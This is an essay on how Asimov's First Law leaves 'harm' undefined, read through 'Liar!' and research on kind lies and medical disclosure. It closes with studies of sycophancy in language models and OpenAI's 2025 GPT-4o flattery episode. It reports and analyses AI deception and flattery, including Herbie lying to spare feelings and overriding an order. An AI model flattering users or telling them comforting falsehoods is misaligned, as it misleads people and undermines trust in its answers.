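# The undefinable concept of harm in Asimov's robot stories

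## The First Law and its two words, injure and harm

The Three Laws of Robotics are rules that the American writer Isaac Asimov (1920–1992) devised for the robots in his science fiction. *The Rest of the Robots* (Asimov, 1964), a volume of his stories with his own commentary, gives their standard wording. Under the First Law, a robot "may not injure a human being" and may not, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm". The Second Law requires a robot to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with the first two.

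The First Law forbids a robot to "injure" a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to "come to harm". The laws define neither term, and the two are not quite synonyms in everyday English. "Injure" usually suggests bodily damage, while "harm" more easily covers damage to a person's money, reputation or prospects. Read strictly, the law could require a robot to stop a bully from humiliating somebody but allow the robot to humiliate that person itself.

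Asimov's characters show no sign of reading the law that way, and they use the two words interchangeably. In *I, Robot*, the 1950 collection of Asimov's early robot stories, a general says he will quote the law, then says "harm" where the standard wording has "injure". Elsewhere in the book, a psychologist asks what kind of harm the law covers, lists some examples, and asks whether they are "injury". For practical purposes, "harm" is the law's one key term, and how the law applies depends on what that word means.

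### The stories and their order

Asimov started writing about robots in 1940, partly because he was bored with stories in which robots destroyed their creators. He recalled that the magazines he grew up reading constantly repeated this plot, which followed the pattern of Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* and Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* He preferred to think of a robot as a manufactured article. He reasoned that engineers clever enough to build a thinking machine would surely build safeguards into it, just as knives have hilts and stairs have banisters, though he acknowledged that the safeguards might not be perfect.

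Asimov's first robot story, about a mechanical nursemaid, came out in September 1940 and did not mention any laws. The contents page of Astounding Science-Fiction (1941) for May lists "Liar!" at page 43. That story introduces the First Law by itself, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics*, and all three laws first appeared together in "Runaround" in March 1942. Asimov credited their formulation to John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding*, and to a conversation the two men had in December 1940. Campbell thought the laws were already implicit in the stories. "Little Lost Robot", in which some robots have a shortened First Law, appeared in March 1947.

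*I, Robot*, published in 1950 by the specialty publisher Gnome Press (Gunn, 2021), collected nine of these stories. For the book, Asimov revised the nursemaid story, by then titled "Robbie". In the revised version, a father reassures his wife by citing the First Law and telling her that it is "a mathematical impossibility" for a robot to harm a human being. Anyone who reads the book from the beginning therefore meets the law as a guarantee well before a character questions what it guarantees, whereas magazine readers in 1941 met the law and the trouble over its meaning in the same story.

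The robots come from a fictional company, United States Robots and Mechanical Men, or U.S. Robots. Its best-known employee is Susan Calvin, whose reminiscences link the stories in the book. She is 75 and about to retire, and a young journalist is interviewing her. Calvin joined the firm in 2008 as a "robopsychologist", a profession Asimov invented for her. She was trained to calculate the variables of a robot's brain and to design brains on paper whose responses to a given stimulus she could predict accurately. Many of the plots begin when this kind of prediction fails. Two of her colleagues also appear in the stories about harm: Alfred Lanning, the director of research, and Peter Bogert, a mathematician.

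### What the laws are inside a robot

Asimov wrote that he intended the three laws "to place in words the basic design of the robot brains". The English sentences paraphrase that design, and are not rules that a robot looks up. The brains are "positronic", made of platinum-iridium sponge, and the production and destruction of positrons marks out their paths of thought, though Asimov said he did not know how. In "Little Lost Robot", Bogert treats the First Law as part of the brain's mathematics when he says that removing it would leave the brain's equations with "no nonimaginary solutions".

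"Runaround" explains how the Laws work in the most detail. Two engineers, Gregory Powell and Mike Donovan, are stranded at a mining station on the sunlit side of Mercury, and the equipment that shields them from the heat is failing. They need selenium to repair it, so they send a robot, Speedy, to a selenium pool seventeen miles away. Five hours later he has not come back, and Donovan's radio plot shows him circling the pool.

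Powell works out why Speedy is circling the pool. Each law sets up what he calls a potential in the brain, a push towards or away from an action, and when the laws conflict the robot follows the stronger push. Normally an order outweighs danger to the robot, so a robot told to walk into danger does so. But Speedy is a very expensive model, so his makers have strengthened his Third Law, and Donovan gave the order casually, which left the Second Law push weak. Carbon monoxide, which corrodes iron, is seeping out of the ground near the pool. As Speedy approaches, the push away from the gas grows while the push from the order stays the same. He circles the pool along the line where the two pushes are equal.

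The engineers first try throwing jars of oxalic acid behind Speedy. The heat breaks the acid down into more carbon monoxide, and Speedy retreats until the Second and Third Laws balance again. When the gas drifts off, he goes back to his old circle, because the added danger only moved the point of balance. So Powell walks out into sunlight that his suit can withstand for about twenty minutes, goes too far to get back unaided, and calls for help.

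That brings in the First Law, whose potential is supposed to outweigh those of the other Laws. An antique robot that Powell had ridden out on comes after him, even though it was built never to move without a human rider and he orders it to stay away. Speedy, confused by the deadlock, takes longer. He takes one step forward when Powell tells him it is life or death, then stops, and comes to the rescue only after Powell shouts that he is dying.

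The gas set off Speedy's Third Law potential, and a robot's own judgment that a person may come to harm sets off its First Law potential. For the robot, "harm" therefore means whatever raises that potential, which may differ from what its designers meant when they wrote the law. "Runaround" never exposes the difference, because anyone would count roasting to death as harm. The difference would show in a robot that knew something about people that its designers had not expected it to know.

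The early stories give reasons to expect such surprises. In "Liar!", Bogert says that making a single positronic brain takes 75,234 separate operations, each dependent on at least five factors. Nobody checks how something that complicated understands a particular word. Robots also learn. When Bogert argues in "Little Lost Robot" that the makers don't impress obscenity on a robot's brain, Calvin retorts that "original impressionment is not everything" and that a robot can tell from tone and occasion that a man is insulting it. If a robot can learn what an insult is that way, it can presumably also learn ideas about what hurts people.

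Clarke (1993), an information technology consultant, made the most thorough attempt to treat the laws as an engineering specification. *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* examines the stories as an extended thought experiment about design. Clarke concluded that the laws are not absolute, since their force varies with a robot's programming, experience, earlier instructions and circumstances. He also noted how much their effect depends on definitions outside the laws themselves. Engineers could change whom the First Law protects, without changing its wording, by giving a robot a narrow description of a human being, based on skin colour or accent, for example. They could also define "harm" narrowly. A robot that recognised only broken bones and burns as harm could obey the First Law by that definition and still make its owner miserable.

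### Three questions about harm

Asimov remarked that the Three Laws contained "just enough ambiguity" to supply the conflicts and uncertainties that new stories needed. To his relief, he could always find another angle in their sixty-one words, nineteen of which belong to the First Law. That ambiguity is also a defect in the specification, and his fictional engineers spend a good part of their careers coping with it.

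Many of these plots don't depend on the meaning of harm. "Runaround", for example, depends on the relative strength of two laws. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction lists quibbles over definitions as a common source of Asimov's puzzles, but its example is the word "human". Clarke calls defining injury and harm "particularly problematic", because a robot would have to distinguish between death, mortal danger and injuries that aren't life-threatening, and also take emotional hurt into account.

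When a story does centre on harm, the difficulty is usually one of three. It helps to keep these separate because a person can settle one and still be undecided about the others.

A broken arm counts as harm under the First Law. It is less clear whether psychological harm, meaning grief, humiliation or lost hope without bodily injury, also counts, or damage to a reputation, or the loss of a job. The main story on this question is "Liar!", in which a robot treats hurt feelings as injury and lies to prevent them. When Calvin asks Bogert in that story what kind of harm the law means, he answers without thinking that it means any kind, which commits him to far more than he realises.

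The robot nursemaid Robbie snatches a little girl out of the path of a tractor and knocks the breath out of her. In Clarke's reading, he has judged that brief breathlessness is the lesser harm. A robot that could not make such judgements would be useless, since almost anything it does around people carries some risk to them. But the First Law sets no threshold for how severe or how likely a harm must be, and it gives no way to weigh a small harm that is nearly certain against a grave one that is improbable. Clarke finds Asimov's own stories inconsistent on this point. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the machines that run the world economy technically break the First Law, though only for "very small values of 'harm'", according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction.

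The First Law forbids a robot both to injure a human and to let one come to harm through inaction, but it does not establish whether the two are equally bad. A robot that can save one person only by hurting another therefore cannot tell from the wording which part of the law takes priority. Asimov traced the inaction clause to "The Latest Decalogue", a satire in which the Victorian poet Arthur Hugh Clough mocks people who think that they must not kill but need not go to much trouble to keep anyone alive. A later novel that Clarke quotes supplies the rule of thumb that harm done by an active deed generally outweighs harm done "through passivity", other things being roughly equal. The weakened First Law of "Little Lost Robot" goes much further and leaves the inaction clause out.

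Asimov's "First Law", a tall tale from 1956 that he reprinted with a disclaimer of responsibility, bears on this last difficulty. In it, Donovan tells some drinking companions that he once knew a robot that disobeyed the First Law. When one of them asks whether he means that it harmed a human being, Donovan says, "In a way." The robot had abandoned him in a storm on Saturn's moon Titan. The storm died down half an hour later and he walked back to base unhurt. He still counts the law as broken, though the robot did nothing to him. His listener's paraphrase, that disobeying the law means harming someone, doesn't cover the case. The official wording barely covers it, because Donovan never did "come to harm". The robot left him in danger, and for that to be a breach, the law has to cover risk as well as damage.

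The answers also affect one another. Suppose Bogert is right that every kind of hurt counts. Suppose also that no hurt is too small to count, and that failing to prevent one is as bad as causing it. A robot that understood people well would then be permitted to do very little, since most of what it said or left unsaid would disappoint somebody slightly. The ordinary models at U.S. Robots avoid this problem because they cannot tell what people are feeling.

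## The robot in "Liar!" that counts hurt feelings as harm

The robot in "Liar!", RB-34, nicknamed Herbie, can tell what people are feeling because he reads minds. The first thirty-three robots of his model were normal, and nobody at U.S. Robots knows why he is different. Milton Ashe, a young officer of the company, has walked Herbie most of the way to the testing rooms when he realises that he has been holding a conversation without speaking. Only Ashe, Lanning, Bogert and Calvin know about the ability, and they agree to keep it secret until they can explain it. Ashe checks the assembly line, Lanning and Bogert handle the mathematics, and Calvin studies the robot.

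Susan Calvin brings Herbie textbooks, which bore him. He prefers sentimental novels because they help him understand the minds he reads. He admits that he can't understand everything in those minds, because his own has so little in common with a human one.

### What Herbie tells each of them

Calvin is 38 and secretly in love with Ashe, who is 35. Herbie knows this because she thinks about it all the time. When she realises that he knows, she tells him bitterly that she is not attractive or young, and she starts to sob. Herbie offers to help by telling her what Ashe thinks. She says she doesn't want to know and orders him to keep quiet, but he tells her that Ashe loves her. She then asks about a pretty blonde visitor whom Ashe once spent a whole day showing around the plant, and Herbie says the woman is Ashe's first cousin. Calvin is overjoyed. She says she had sometimes pretended that to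 herself without really believing it, so Herbie presumably took the cousin story from her daydreams.

Oddly, the company's expert on robot minds believes all this. LitCharts' *Herbie Character Analysis*, an entry in an online study guide, attributes her belief to how hard it is not to think of robots as humans. *Damned Lies and Robotics* (2021), a blog post comparing the magazine text with the book, suggests that Herbie was altering her thoughts as well as reading them. Its evidence is a 1941 passage about Herbie's whispering voice, most of which Asimov cut for the 1950 book. The book itself supports the simpler explanation that she badly wanted it to be true. She starts wearing make-up, and Ashe says she has started talking as if she were happy about something.

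Bogert comes to Herbie because he and Lanning disagree about the mathematics of the robot's telepathy. Herbie looks over Bogert's reasoning, says he sees no mistake, and adds that Bogert is the better mathematician. Bogert also wants Lanning's job. Lanning is nearly seventy and has been director for almost thirty years, so Bogert asks, after some hesitation, whether Lanning is thinking of resigning. Herbie says that Lanning has already resigned, effective once they have solved the mystery of Herbie, and that Bogert will be the next director.

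Lanning spends the following morning testing Herbie and leaves with a page of the robot's calculations, which support Lanning's conclusion about the disputed equation. Herbie has now endorsed both sides of the argument, and the story never reveals which was right. Lanning also asks what went wrong in the manufacturing, and Herbie says he doesn't know.

Herbie's lies are exposed at noon that day, in two different rooms. Ashe shows Calvin a sketch of a house he hopes to buy, then confides that he is marrying the woman who visited the plant. Calvin stumbles up two flights of stairs to Herbie, who gives her a glass of water and tells her that she is dreaming, that she will soon wake up and laugh at herself, and that Ashe does love her. She clings to this for a moment, then pushes him away, accuses him of trying to drive her into schizophrenia, and suddenly realizes why he has been lying.

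Meanwhile, Lanning tells Bogert that he is handing the problem to an outside board. Bogert refuses to allow it, and when Lanning threatens to suspend him, he retorts that he knows about Lanning's resignation. Lanning has not resigned, and the two men go to confront Herbie. Lanning asks whether Herbie has discussed him with Bogert, and Herbie lies again and says no. Bogert demands that Herbie repeat what he said the day before, and Herbie starts to answer but stops. When Lanning asks outright about the resignation, Herbie shakes his head faintly and says nothing. The two men want opposite answers, so with both of them present, any answer would hurt one of them.

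### Why a mind-reader has to count hurt feelings

Calvin tells Lanning and Bogert that nothing is wrong with Herbie. After Bogert recites the First Law and agrees that it covers any kind of harm, she asks him about hurt feelings, deflated egos and blasted hopes. Lanning begins to ask what a robot would know about such things, then realizes that Herbie does know about them. Herbie can see that an unwelcome answer will hurt, so he gives the answer the person wants to hear.

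Lanning's unfinished question explains Herbie's behavior. Herbie has the same First Law as the other thirty-three RB robots and differs only in what he knows. If Bogert had asked an ordinary RB robot whether Lanning had resigned, it would have said no, or that it didn't know. It would not have known that its answer would disappoint Bogert, so no First Law potential would have built up.

A robot must therefore detect a harm before the law can make it act on it. The more kinds of harm it can detect, the more the law requires of it, even though the law's nineteen words stay the same. The engineers could say that the law covered "any kind" of harm, and build robots on that understanding for years, because their robots could not detect most kinds.

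A robot doesn't have to be telepathic like Herbie to count hurt feelings as harm. Clarke extends the argument to any robot that has, or develops, an awareness of human feelings. He cites a later novel in which a robot reasons that repelling a friendly gesture would injure someone, a conclusion that requires only ordinary social perception. If Calvin had told an ordinary robot that she was miserable about Ashe, it would have faced a smaller version of Herbie's problem.

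A robot can detect hurt without counting it as harm, just as a dentist can see that a patient is in pain without concluding that the treatment is harming him. Herbie must get from "this will disappoint him" to "this will harm him", and the story never explains how. Shmoop's *RB-34, aka Herbie*, another study guide, describes him as having a slightly expanded view of the First Law. For example, he might not tell a man that his fly is undone, because the news would embarrass him. The guide also raises the question of who decides what it means to hurt someone, and observes that the robots seem to decide for themselves. Calvin would object to "expanded", since on her account Herbie applies the law exactly as Bogert states it. The question is still fair, because no engineer at U.S. Robots decided whether embarrassment counts as harm.

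Calvin's explanation also leaves out part of her own case. She says that Herbie gives people the answers they want when they ask him a question, but she hadn't asked him whether Ashe loved her. She had told him to keep quiet, and he spoke anyway. The First Law's inaction clause explains this better. Calvin was already suffering, and Herbie believed that he could relieve it, so keeping silent would have allowed a human being to come to harm. That overrode her order, which he had to obey only under the Second Law.

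### The dilemma that destroys him

Calvin then asks Herbie whether he knows at what point in the assembly the fault arose, and he says yes, almost inaudibly. Bogert objects that Herbie may be saying so only because Calvin wants to hear it. This is a good objection because nobody can now take Herbie's answers at face value. Calvin dismisses it, arguing that a robot who can read both mathematicians' minds must know at least as much as the two combined.

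Herbie refuses to give the solution. Lanning and Bogert both tell him they want it, but he can see that underneath they don't want it from a machine. "You can't lose face to me without being hurt," he tells them. Their consent doesn't change his decision, and the First Law doesn't mention consent. In explaining this, he also tells two proud men a humiliating truth about themselves, which he had avoided doing until then.

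Calvin walks slowly towards him, reciting the two sides of his predicament over and over. Set out in order, her argument has four premises:

1. Herbie must not cause any hurt, or allow any through inaction.
2. Giving Lanning and Bogert the solution will hurt them, because a machine will have outdone them.
3. Withholding the solution will hurt them, because they want it and know that he has it.
4. He must either give it or withhold it.

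If all four are true, the law forbids everything Herbie can do. He backs against the wall, drops to his knees and begs Calvin to stop. Then he screams and collapses. Bogert thinks he is dead, but Calvin says he is "not dead -- merely insane". Herbie will never speak again. This is a mental freeze-out, the breakdown of a robot that finds every option forbidden.

The premises are open to some challenge. Lanning tries to get around the fourth premise by offering to leave the room with Bogert so that Herbie can tell Calvin, whose pride is not at stake. Herbie replies that the men would still know where the answer came from. He insists that they want to solve the problem themselves, but nobody suggests that he give them hints until they do. Hints might have failed too, but Calvin gives Herbie no time to think of them.

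The third premise traps Herbie by ruling out silence. Minutes earlier, when either answer about the resignation would have hurt one of the two men, he said nothing. Silence can't have been painless for them, but he seems to have treated it as safe. Calvin makes him agree aloud that his silence hurts them as well. Here again she relies on the inaction clause, because a robot that the law forbade only to cause harm could have stayed silent.

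Readers have described the conflict in other ways. *I, Robot – part 6* (2012), a post on the Philosophical Asides blog, mixes up the two deadlocks by having Calvin demand that Herbie tell each mathematician which of them will get the director's job. *Damned Lies and Robotics* treats the dilemma as partly one of obedience, with Herbie torn between following an order and sparing people's feelings. But the First Law alone traps him, because both answering and staying silent would hurt someone. If he only had to choose between an order and people's feelings, the First Law would override the Second. He would have disobeyed the order and survived, just as he ignored Calvin when she told him to keep quiet.

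That also makes Herbie's position worse than Speedy's in "Runaround". Speedy could circle at the distance where the Second and Third Laws balanced, but the First Law pushes Herbie both to tell and not to tell, and he has no middle course.

### What the contradiction depends on

In the final scene, two senior scientists will feel either embarrassed or frustrated, and neither hurt is serious. The situation is fatal to Herbie because harm in the story includes feelings like these, and the ban on harm doesn't let him weigh one harm against another. The table shows what happens when either the meaning of harm or the ban changes.

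| | The ban allows no weighing | The ban allows weighing |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm includes hurt feelings** | The law forbids both speaking and silence, and Herbie breaks down. | Herbie chooses whichever hurts less. |
| **Harm means bodily injury only** | Neither choice counts as harm, so Herbie obeys his orders and speaks. | The result is the same, since there is nothing to weigh. |

Herbie would not break down if harm meant only physical injury, or if he could weigh one harm against another, but each change has a drawback. The narrower meaning would let robots humiliate people, and the contradiction would still return whenever a robot could save one person only by injuring another. Weighing harms is the more general remedy, and Asimov later gave his robots a rule for choosing between them, but someone must still decide how much weight to give a scientist's hurt pride.

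### The pain of being found out

If Herbie was trying to prevent pain, he did it badly. Ashe's wedding would have exposed the lie to Calvin even if Ashe had never told her he was getting married, and the truth hurt more after she had spent days believing that Ashe loved her. Bogert would eventually have noticed that Lanning was still director. Herbie could read both Ashe's and Calvin's minds, so he presumably knew enough to foresee this.

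Everything Herbie does is consistent with a robot that responds to immediate pain. The clearest case is his lie that Calvin is dreaming, which could comfort her only until she noticed that she was awake. He does take some care to make his lies believable. He calls the blonde visitor a cousin, and he says the resignation is delayed, which explains why Bogert hasn't heard of it. These details help his listeners believe him at the time, but they don't keep the lies from being discovered eventually.

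Herbie's way of detecting harm may explain this. He reads what is in a person's mind now, and the misery Calvin will feel when she hears about the wedding isn't there yet. To foresee it, he would have to predict her reaction, using the understanding of people that he says he lacks. He can do this to some extent, since he correctly foresees that Lanning and Bogert will guess where Calvin got the solution. He seems able to look a few minutes ahead, and the First Law does not specify how far ahead a robot must look.

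More foresight would not have saved the robot. If he had also counted the pain of discovery in his first conversation with Calvin, he would have seen that the truth would hurt her immediately, a lie would hurt her later, and silence would leave her sobbing. A ban on harm that doesn't allow one harm to be weighed against another forbids all three, so he would have broken down on the spot. He needed to be able to judge that a disappointment now was better than a worse one in two weeks. "Liar!" doesn't raise the separate question of whether a kind lie harms somebody who never discovers it, because nobody in the story stays deceived for long enough.

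*Damned Lies and Robotics* discusses whether Herbie could have learned, with some help, to keep his mind reading secret. Giskard, another mind-reading robot in Asimov's later novels, has the sense not to tell people what he can do. Such secrecy would have removed the third premise of Calvin's argument, because nobody resents a robot for withholding an answer they don't know it has. But Herbie revealed his ability to the first person he met, before he knew he was unusual.

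### Whether harm to Herbie counts

Lanning accuses Calvin of destroying Herbie on purpose, and she doesn't deny it. "He deserved it," she says. She had little practical reason to do it. Lanning had said at the outset that telepathy would be the most important advance in robotics in decades if they could explain it, and Calvin thought Herbie was the only one who could. Decades later, she tells the journalist that there was never another like him. *Damned Lies and Robotics* raises the question of whether the act was necessary or was revenge for her humiliation. The Philosophical Asides post calls it vengeance, and the text favours that reading.

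Calvin has done nothing wrong under the laws. The First Law protects only human beings and binds only robots. The Third Law gives a robot a reason to preserve itself, but doesn't oblige anyone else to preserve it. Early in the story, Lanning asks Calvin to find out what "harm" telepathy has done to Herbie's ordinary properties, but he means something like damage to equipment. After Herbie collapses, Lanning shudders as he touches the robot's face. He then leads Bogert away, remarking that "a thinking robot of this type is worthless anyway".

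The First Law doesn't mention harm to robots, but that doesn't prove such harm is unimportant, and the scene suggests that it matters a good deal. *I Ought to be Thy Adam* (Googe, 2017), a master's thesis on personhood in *I, Robot*, argues that the reader is likely to sympathize with Herbie, while Calvin ignores his distress. She keeps insisting on how much a small blow to their pride would hurt two men, and she uses that hurt to destroy Herbie as he begs her to stop.

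TV Tropes, a fan-written catalogue of plot devices, also reads the destruction as a punishment that in effect kills Herbie. It suggests that the episode may have cemented Calvin's belief that robots are tools. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of *I, Robot*, where she calls robots "a cleaner, better breed than we are". It also doesn't fit "Liar!" very well, because nobody thinks that a tool deserves punishment. Calvin has just explained that Herbie was obeying the law and that nothing was wrong with him, and Herbie says he had to do it. A few minutes later she blames him for a choice that, by her own account, he never had, and her last word to him is "Liar!"

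Calvin admires robots but isn't protective of them. When she learns in "Little Lost Robot" that one dangerous robot is hiding among sixty-two harmless ones, her first advice is to destroy all sixty-three. Bogert objects only because the robots cost thirty thousand dollars each. Googe stresses that robots in these stories remain company property, however intelligent they become, and that the company can destroy them when it sees fit.

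## Lies told to spare feelings, by people and by language models

Herbie's lies did his listeners little good because the truth came out within days. Many kind lies go undiscovered for much longer. A guest praises a dull dinner, the host is pleased, and neither mentions it again. If a lie like that avoids harm altogether, Herbie's mistake was to tell lies that were bound to come out. If it only delays or hides the harm, a robot that must not harm people has a reason to avoid even lies that nobody will detect.

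### What a kind lie can cost

The most obvious harm of a kind lie is the pain of discovering it. The person who was lied to gets the bad news anyway, and also learns that someone they trusted thought they couldn't take it. But this harm occurs only if the lie is discovered, so by itself it is as much a reason to lie carefully as to be honest.

People also act on false beliefs. Bogert, for example, risked his job because he believed in a resignation that Herbie had invented. A false belief can do harm even if the person never learns the truth. A writer who hears only praise may spend ten years on novels that nobody will publish and think the publishers are at fault.

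Deception is less clearly a harm in itself when the person never finds out and never acts on the false belief. The usual test is the experience machine, which the American philosopher Robert Nozick described in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The machine could give people any experience they liked. Users would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, unaware of the tank, and seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought that most of us would refuse to plug in, because we want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, as well as to feel as though we had. If he was right, a false belief can deprive people of something they care about even if the experience feels perfect and they never learn the truth.

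The machine is an imperfect test of lying because its users choose it, while people who are lied to usually have no say. It also takes away much more than the truth, since someone floating in a tank does nothing, while a cook who hears a kind lie about her soup has still made it. A closer test would be a version of "Liar!" in which Ashe never marries and, out of pity, spends decades pretending to love Calvin. She would feel loved and live much as loved people do, but many readers would probably still feel sorry for her.

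Someone who thinks that only experiences matter can reply that this pity is unreliable. The reader knows that Ashe is pretending, and it is hard to picture Calvin's life without picturing her finding out. Refusing the machine may also reflect attachment to the life one already has. In a 2010 study, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the case by asking students to imagine they were already in the machine, and many chose to stay. That weakens Nozick's argument but doesn't refute it, because many others chose to leave.

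If a lie harms someone who never discovers it, the size of the harm seems to depend on how much the false belief matters. A woman who is wrong all her life about whether her husband loves her is seriously harmed, while one who is wrong about her soup is hardly harmed at all. A defender of kind lies can therefore accept that deception always does some harm and argue that the pain it prevents is sometimes worse.

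### When people approve of a kind lie

Emma Levine, a behavioural scientist at the University of Chicago, ran a series of experiments with hundreds of participants to study when people accept the argument that a lie prevents harm. According to a summary by Chicago Booth, the university's business school, most people don't think that sparing someone's feelings is enough to justify a lie. They approve of lying when the truth would cause "unnecessary harm", which depends on how painful the truth would be, how valuable it is in the long run, and whether the person could learn from it. If a colleague in an ill-fitting suit is about to give an important presentation and has no time to change, many people think it right to say that the suit looks fine.

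In one study, participants read about a manager who had a list of employees to lay off within the next month. One of those employees dropped in on a Friday afternoon to ask for news. Just under 23% of participants said it would be acceptable for the manager to lie. When the employee was getting married the next day, 52% said it would be.

That lie could only delay the pain, since the employee would hear about the layoff within a month. About half the participants apparently thought an untroubled wedding was worth the delay, and they had a point, because the same news can hurt more on one day than on another. But they may have given too little thought to the decisions the employee would make before hearing the news. Someone who expects to keep a job will probably spend more on a honeymoon than someone who knows the job is ending.

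Levine identified eight kinds of situation in which most respondents accepted lying. They accepted it when the listener was emotionally fragile, was near death or would find the truth confusing. They also accepted lies that helped someone save face in public or concentrate on something important, and lies about trivial matters, matters of taste, or things the listener couldn't control.

Levine tested whether people approve of such lies because they imagine telling them. Some participants took the liar's position, some that of the person lied to, and others that of an outside judge. A majority in every group endorsed the lie when the truth would hurt a good deal at the time and be of little use later. One participant wrote that if a negligent driver killed their dog, they would rather be told that it had died peacefully in its sleep.

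Levine and Schweitzer (2014), in *Are liars ethical?*, reported three studies in which people judged those who told lies to benefit others as more moral than those who told the truth. One of the studies compared altruistic lies with selfish truths, a comparison that somewhat favours the liars. In an interview with Wharton (2014), the business school where she then worked, Levine interpreted the findings to mean that people who say "Don't lie to me" mostly mean "Don't be really selfish".

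This is good evidence about what people approve of, but it doesn't show that the lies prevent as much harm as people suppose. Levine's later work with Taya Cohen suggests that they prevent less. Levine and Cohen asked some participants to be completely honest with everyone in their lives for three days. In other experiments, participants answered difficult personal questions honestly in front of someone close to them, or gave that person negative feedback. The University of Chicago's *People can afford to be more honest than they think* reports that, across the experiments, honesty was more pleasant and brought people closer together than participants had expected. People therefore overestimate the harm that honesty does, so those who lie only to prevent unnecessary harm will lie too often.

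Those who lie to spare feelings may also choose the wrong people to lie to. *I Like the Food You Made!*, a study of overly positive feedback, reports in its full title that people are most likely to give it to those who want to excel at a task and who handle failure badly. Handling failure badly is a reason to be gentle with someone, but people who want to excel also have the most use for an accurate assessment, so by Levine's standard the harm the truth does them is often necessary.

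Habitual lying also does harm that isn't apparent from a single lie. If a friend would praise a soup however it tasted, the praise contains no information about the soup, and a cook who knows this will get little comfort from it. Herbie's answers lost their value in the same way once his listeners knew he was lying to spare their feelings. This may partly explain a pattern that Jensen, Levine and colleagues describe in *Lying is ethical, but honesty is the best policy*. People judge some lies to be ethical, yet they still prefer unconditional honesty, because they want to avoid the lies that do harm.

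### What doctors told cancer patients

Medicine probably has the longest record of professionals withholding the truth to prevent harm. Donald Oken's survey of Chicago physicians, published in 1961, is the best known of several on the subject. *The attitude towards disclosure of bad news to cancer patients* reports that 90% of the 219 doctors he surveyed said they generally did not tell cancer patients their diagnosis. In a 1953 survey of 442 Philadelphia physicians, 31% said they always told patients the details, and in a 1960 survey of 5,000 physicians, 16% did.

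The same article reports surveys from 1948, 1955 and 1962 that asked Americans whether a doctor who discovers that a person has cancer should tell them. Each time, between 60% and 64% gave a clear yes, while the Chicago doctors were nearly unanimous against telling. The article describes public opinion at the time as "not so different" from the doctors' views, but these figures suggest otherwise.

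Dennis Novack and colleagues later gave Oken's questionnaire to the staff of a university hospital. They reported in 1979 that 97% of the 264 doctors who replied preferred to tell patients, the reverse of the profession's usual answer less than twenty years earlier.

Doctors in both surveys mainly cited clinical experience, so the same kind of evidence had supported two opposite policies. Novack's team did not attribute the change to studies done between the surveys showing that the truth did patients no harm. They complained that physicians were still relying on emotional conviction instead of properly designed studies. Doctors who always or never tell patients the truth have little chance to see the effects of the other policy. Other things had changed besides doctors' views of harm, including the treatments they could offer.

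The belief that the truth harms patients also persisted in many places. *Psychological process from hospitalization to death among uninformed terminal liver cancer patients* cites a Japanese government study which found that only 46% of terminal cancer patients had been told of their disease. In one Japanese survey, however, more than 80% of patients said they would want to know. Some doctors feared they could not manage the depression that might follow. In a survey of cancer physicians in a developed Asian country, 9% would tell an older patient directly, and 61% would tell a younger one. Preventing harm to the patient was only part of these physicians' explanation for not telling, since 55% chose the patient's inability to accept the diagnosis as a top reason and 84% chose the family's wishes.

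Withholding a diagnosis can do all the harm of a kind lie. The patient may work it out as the illness gets worse, and before then may agree to treatments, or put off a will or a visit, believing there is plenty of time. This harm counts differently if the patient has asked not to know. *Disclosure of cancer diagnosis and prognosis* (Miyata, Tachimori and colleagues, 2004) reports on 246 replies to questionnaires sent to Tokyo voters. Of those who wanted to know the full diagnosis without delay, about 70% were still willing to leave the decision to the doctor. Someone who has left that decision to the doctor has less reason to complain about not being told, but has not necessarily agreed to be told something false.

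### How training on approval can reward flattery

Language models are computer programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more text, and companies train some of them further to serve as assistants such as ChatGPT. Researchers call these systems' tendency to tell users what they want to hear sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, made an influential early attempt to explain it. The usual training procedure at the time gave flattery a way in:

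1. People read pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer.
2. Developers use these choices to train a second program, a preference model, which scores any answer by how much people would probably like it.
3. They then adjust the assistant so that it becomes more likely to produce high-scoring answers.
4. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the scores will reflect this, and the assistant will learn to agree.

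To see whether people have that preference, the researchers took 15,000 of these comparisons and had a language model label the answers on 23 features, such as whether an answer was truthful or matched the user's beliefs. They then weighted the features to estimate the probability that people would prefer one answer to the other. This model correctly predicted people's choices in 71.3% of new pairs. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, but no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6%, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

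"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" reports a test of the preference model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. The model scored a well-written answer endorsing the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the endorsement, but they scored lower 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. People comparing the same kinds of answers also tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

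The evidence that training for human approval increases flattery is mixed. Some kinds of flattery increased while Anthropic trained Claude 2 against its preference model, but two kinds became less common when the researchers instead picked the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers. Some flattery also existed before this training began, so human approval can't be the only cause.

More recent work supports the view that sycophancy has more than one origin. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues) tested 13 versions of openly available models, taken from successive stages of training. Dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from models that had learned only from text, but present in every model with further training. The paper also identified a second kind of sycophancy with a different origin. The results, published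 in October 2026, indicate that the problem is not confined to the assistants of 2023.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company finished rolling it out on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. In an early assessment, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said it believed that several changes had together weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. One of those changes added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

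None of OpenAI's checks before release specifically measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers thought that the model "felt" slightly off. The company's written guidance for models already discouraged sycophancy, and a former OpenAI safety researcher pointed out the contradiction to Fortune (2025). In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Herbie's lies had a similar fault, since he too went by how people felt at the time.

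### What flattery does to users

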